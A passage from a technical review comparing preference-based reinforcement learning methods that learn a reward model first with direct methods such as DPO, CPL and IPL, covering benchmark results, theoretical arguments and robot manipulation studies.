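| Reward network, original version | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer, original version | 79.2 |
| IPL | 79.2 |
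| IQL with the task's true reward | 81.5 |
| Reward network, tuned by Hejna and Sadigh | 83.7 |

Careful tuning and data augmentation raised the reward network's average score by 16 points, more than three times its resulting 4.5-point lead over IPL. Most of that lead comes from Hopper medium-expert, where the reward network scored 103.0 and IPL scored 74.5. The evidence supports IPL as a simpler alternative with similar performance, but not as a better one.

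IPL's results varied less between training runs than the reward network's, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points against 8.2. This difference comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where the reward network's standard deviation was 35 points. Without that dataset, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward network.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested IPL against a reward network on five MetaWorld tasks with scripted labels. With 500 comparisons per task, the reward network succeeded 44% of the time and IPL 41%. IPL led by about 1 percentage point with 1,000 comparisons, 9 with 2,000 and 2 with 4,000. The 9-point lead came largely from the plate-sliding task, where the reward network's success rate fell from 57% with 1,000 comparisons to 24% with 2,000. The researchers drew each set of comparisons at random, so some sets may have been easier to learn from than others.

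Some D4RL tasks barely need correct labels, because offline reinforcement learning can do well on them even with wrong rewards.

### When the recordings contain little to imitate

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by running their main tests on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies. The recordings came from agents that explored without a task, so they contained few examples of the desired behaviour. A script labelled 2,000 pairs of clips by comparing their total rewards. It marked pairs with close totals as ties, except in the point-mass tasks, where it always chose one clip.

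The table gives the average return over the 16 tasks. OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE are two-stage methods. OPRL and CLARIFY choose which clips to have compared, and LiRE learns its reward from ranked lists of clips.

| Method | Explicit reward model | Chooses its comparisons | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | No | No | 192 |
| LiRE | Yes | No | 257 |
| OPPO | No | No | 273 |
| CLARIFY | Yes | Yes | 360 |
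| OPRL | Yes | Yes | 375 |
| FB-PbRL | No separate network | No | 701 |

DPPO beat OPRL on only one of the 16 tasks, and OPPO beat it on three. But OPRL could also request additional labels, so its lead reflects both its reward model and a better choice of queries. Against LiRE, which did not have this advantage, OPPO won eight tasks and lost eight, while DPPO won four and lost twelve.

The direct methods did worst in the point-mass tasks, where a simulated point has to reach a corner of a maze. OPPO and DPPO, which are direct, averaged 24 and 16, while OPRL and LiRE, which learn a reward first, averaged 337 and 102. Random exploration may never produce a complete path to the goal, but a value function can learn one by joining parts of several recordings. OPPO mostly reproduces recorded behaviour, and DPPO moves towards the better of two clips even when both are useless.

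FB-PbRL's much higher scores are better evidence for first learning general features from unlabelled recordings than for direct methods, because FB-PbRL learns values by dynamic programming and its task vector acts as the weights of a linear reward.

The same study also used human labels for robot manipulation, with mixed results. LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4 on the two pen datasets, while DPPO scored above 75 on both. On a button-pressing task, LiRE succeeded about 70% of the time and clearly beat DPPO.

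### When both approaches reach the same policy

Suppose people compare two grips in the same state and choose the first 75% of the time. A reward network that fits these choices gives the first grip a reward 1.1 higher than the second. If the reference policy uses both grips equally and $\beta = 1$, the best policy for this reward uses the first grip 75% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same 75% without training a reward network, because a policy with those probabilities fits the choices best.

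Direct methods and methods that learn a reward first produce the same policy if their networks can represent any function and training finds the best fit. IPL's convergence theorem extends this result to tasks with many steps. The proof about using advantages as rewards implies something similar for CPL and a two-stage method whose reward has no errors. Any difference in practice must come from limited networks, limited data or imperfect training.

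*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why learning a reward model and then training on fresh answers works so well for language models, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The paper finds most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward model needs fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward, while a direct method has to search among all policies.

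A robot could benefit in the same way. The reward for opening a drawer may depend only on how far the drawer is open, while the policy has to move every joint correctly from every position. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where the true reward depends on only a few features, and the two-stage method needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO to find it. The advantage would shrink if the reward were as complicated as the policy, for example if a person cared about the exact style of every movement.

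**Model error.** *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for linear rewards and a related class of simple policies. It finds that the better choice depends on the number of comparisons, the sizes of the reward and policy models, and $\beta$. If the reward model can't represent the person's true reward, learning a reward first leaves a constant extra error, however many comparisons are used. DPO can avoid this error with a suitable choice of $\beta$. Shi and colleagues find that either approach can do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy model is too limited.

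A one-joint robot illustrates both cases. Suppose it can grip a handle at −1 or 1 but misses it at 0, and people prefer either grip to the miss.

- **The reward model is too simple.** A reward proportional to the action can't rank both −1 and 1 above 0. The best fit gives all three actions the same reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. A direct method with a separate probability for each action would learn to avoid 0.
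- **The policy is too simple.** If CPL uses a bell curve of fixed width, one comparison pulls the centre towards 1 and the other towards −1. The loss is lowest with the centre at 0, the action that people rejected both times. A two-stage method with an accurate reward model can try different centres and settle on one of the grips.

P-IQL would also fall into the second trap if its policy were a single bell curve. Its last step imitates the high-value recorded actions, −1 and 1, so the curve would center on their average, which is again 0. The two-stage method does better here because it tries actions and scores the results, so a reward model alone is not enough.

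Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need comparisons that cover all the answers a policy might give. A method that generates fresh answers during training needs coverage only near the reference policy, because it can measure how far the new policy has moved from the reference and penalise that distance.

The earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 shows why. The DPO loss puts no limit on the probability of the third action, which nobody compared. Suppose instead that a reward model gives each action a score between 0 and 1. Even if it wrongly gives the third action a 1 and the others a 0, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ uses the third action only 40% of the time. This protection requires a bounded reward and a penalty that training enforces on the new policy.

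The papers on sample size and coverage assume a language-model setting, in which two answers share a prompt and the model can generate another answer with little compute. The main comparison by Nika and colleagues makes similar assumptions, but they extend it to decisions over several steps. These results don't address the missing state values that arise when robot clips start in different places, and they have limited relevance to P-IQL and the other offline baselines, which learn from fixed data without trying out actions.

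When both kinds of method can generate new behaviour, the difference between them seems smaller in experiments. The online version of PPL did about as well as the two-stage method PEBBLE in simulation. An and colleagues also trained a language model with DPPO and, separately, with PPO, using the same preference predictor and fresh answers for both. People preferred DPPO's answers to the original model's for 69.7% of 300 prompts, and PPO's for 66.7%. That nine-prompt difference could easily be chance.

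### What a separate reward model is still useful for

A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has compared. P-IQL uses it to label every step of a large recording, and PPO uses it to train for millions of steps without further human feedback. Researchers can also inspect the reward model. When Yang and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones for two walking tasks, the predictions bunched in the middle of the range. Policies trained on these predictions did much worse than those trained on the true rewards. A user without the true reward could still check which moments of a clip score highest.

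These uses matter in long real-world tasks. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit reward model for a robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, fold shorts, plate toast and set a table. Overall preferences were too ambiguous for such tasks, since one attempt might be faster and the other more careful. People instead named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and compared two whole attempts on each.

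Their method works in four steps:

1. A reward network built on a vision-language model takes the camera images and the name of a quality, and scores the attempt on that quality. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The network scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of qualities.
3. The policy learns to imitate all the attempts, with these scores as additional inputs.
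4. The robot acts with high scores as inputs. People can compare its new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, Torne and colleagues report a 38-percentage-point improvement over methods that used sparse rewards or ordinary comparisons. The reward network also learned to measure progress without anyone dividing the tasks into stages. Users can change the robot's behaviour without retraining it, for example by asking for a different target bowl. In one simulated test, the goal was to place a nut quickly on the right peg, but the recordings showed a robot placing it quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one.

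The project supports learning an explicit reward, but not the reinforcement learning that usually follows, because its policy learns by imitation and needs no value function. The project also used more detailed questions along with the reward model, so its gain doesn't show how well a direct method would do with the same answers. In principle, a CPL policy could take the name of a quality as an input and train on the comparisons for that quality, which might make it steerable without a reward network.

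Direct methods also partly provide the other advantages of learning a reward first. DPPO and CPL can label new recordings with a preference predictor. IPL can calculate an implicit reward for any recorded step, and a CPL policy can score a step by the log-probability of its action. But the CPL score is a poor guide for a robot that is practicing, because it is low for every unfamiliar action, even one better than any in the recordings. A reward network may also score such an action wrongly, but it can give it a high score.

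A reward network trained on one robot may not transfer to another, which weakens one argument for learning a reward first. If people judge by regret, the network learns advantages that depend on how the original robot moves. A movement that was a mistake for a short arm may be the best choice for a longer one, and the old network would still penalise it. With or without an explicit reward, the learner has to separate the person's goal from the abilities of the robot in the clips to transfer that goal.
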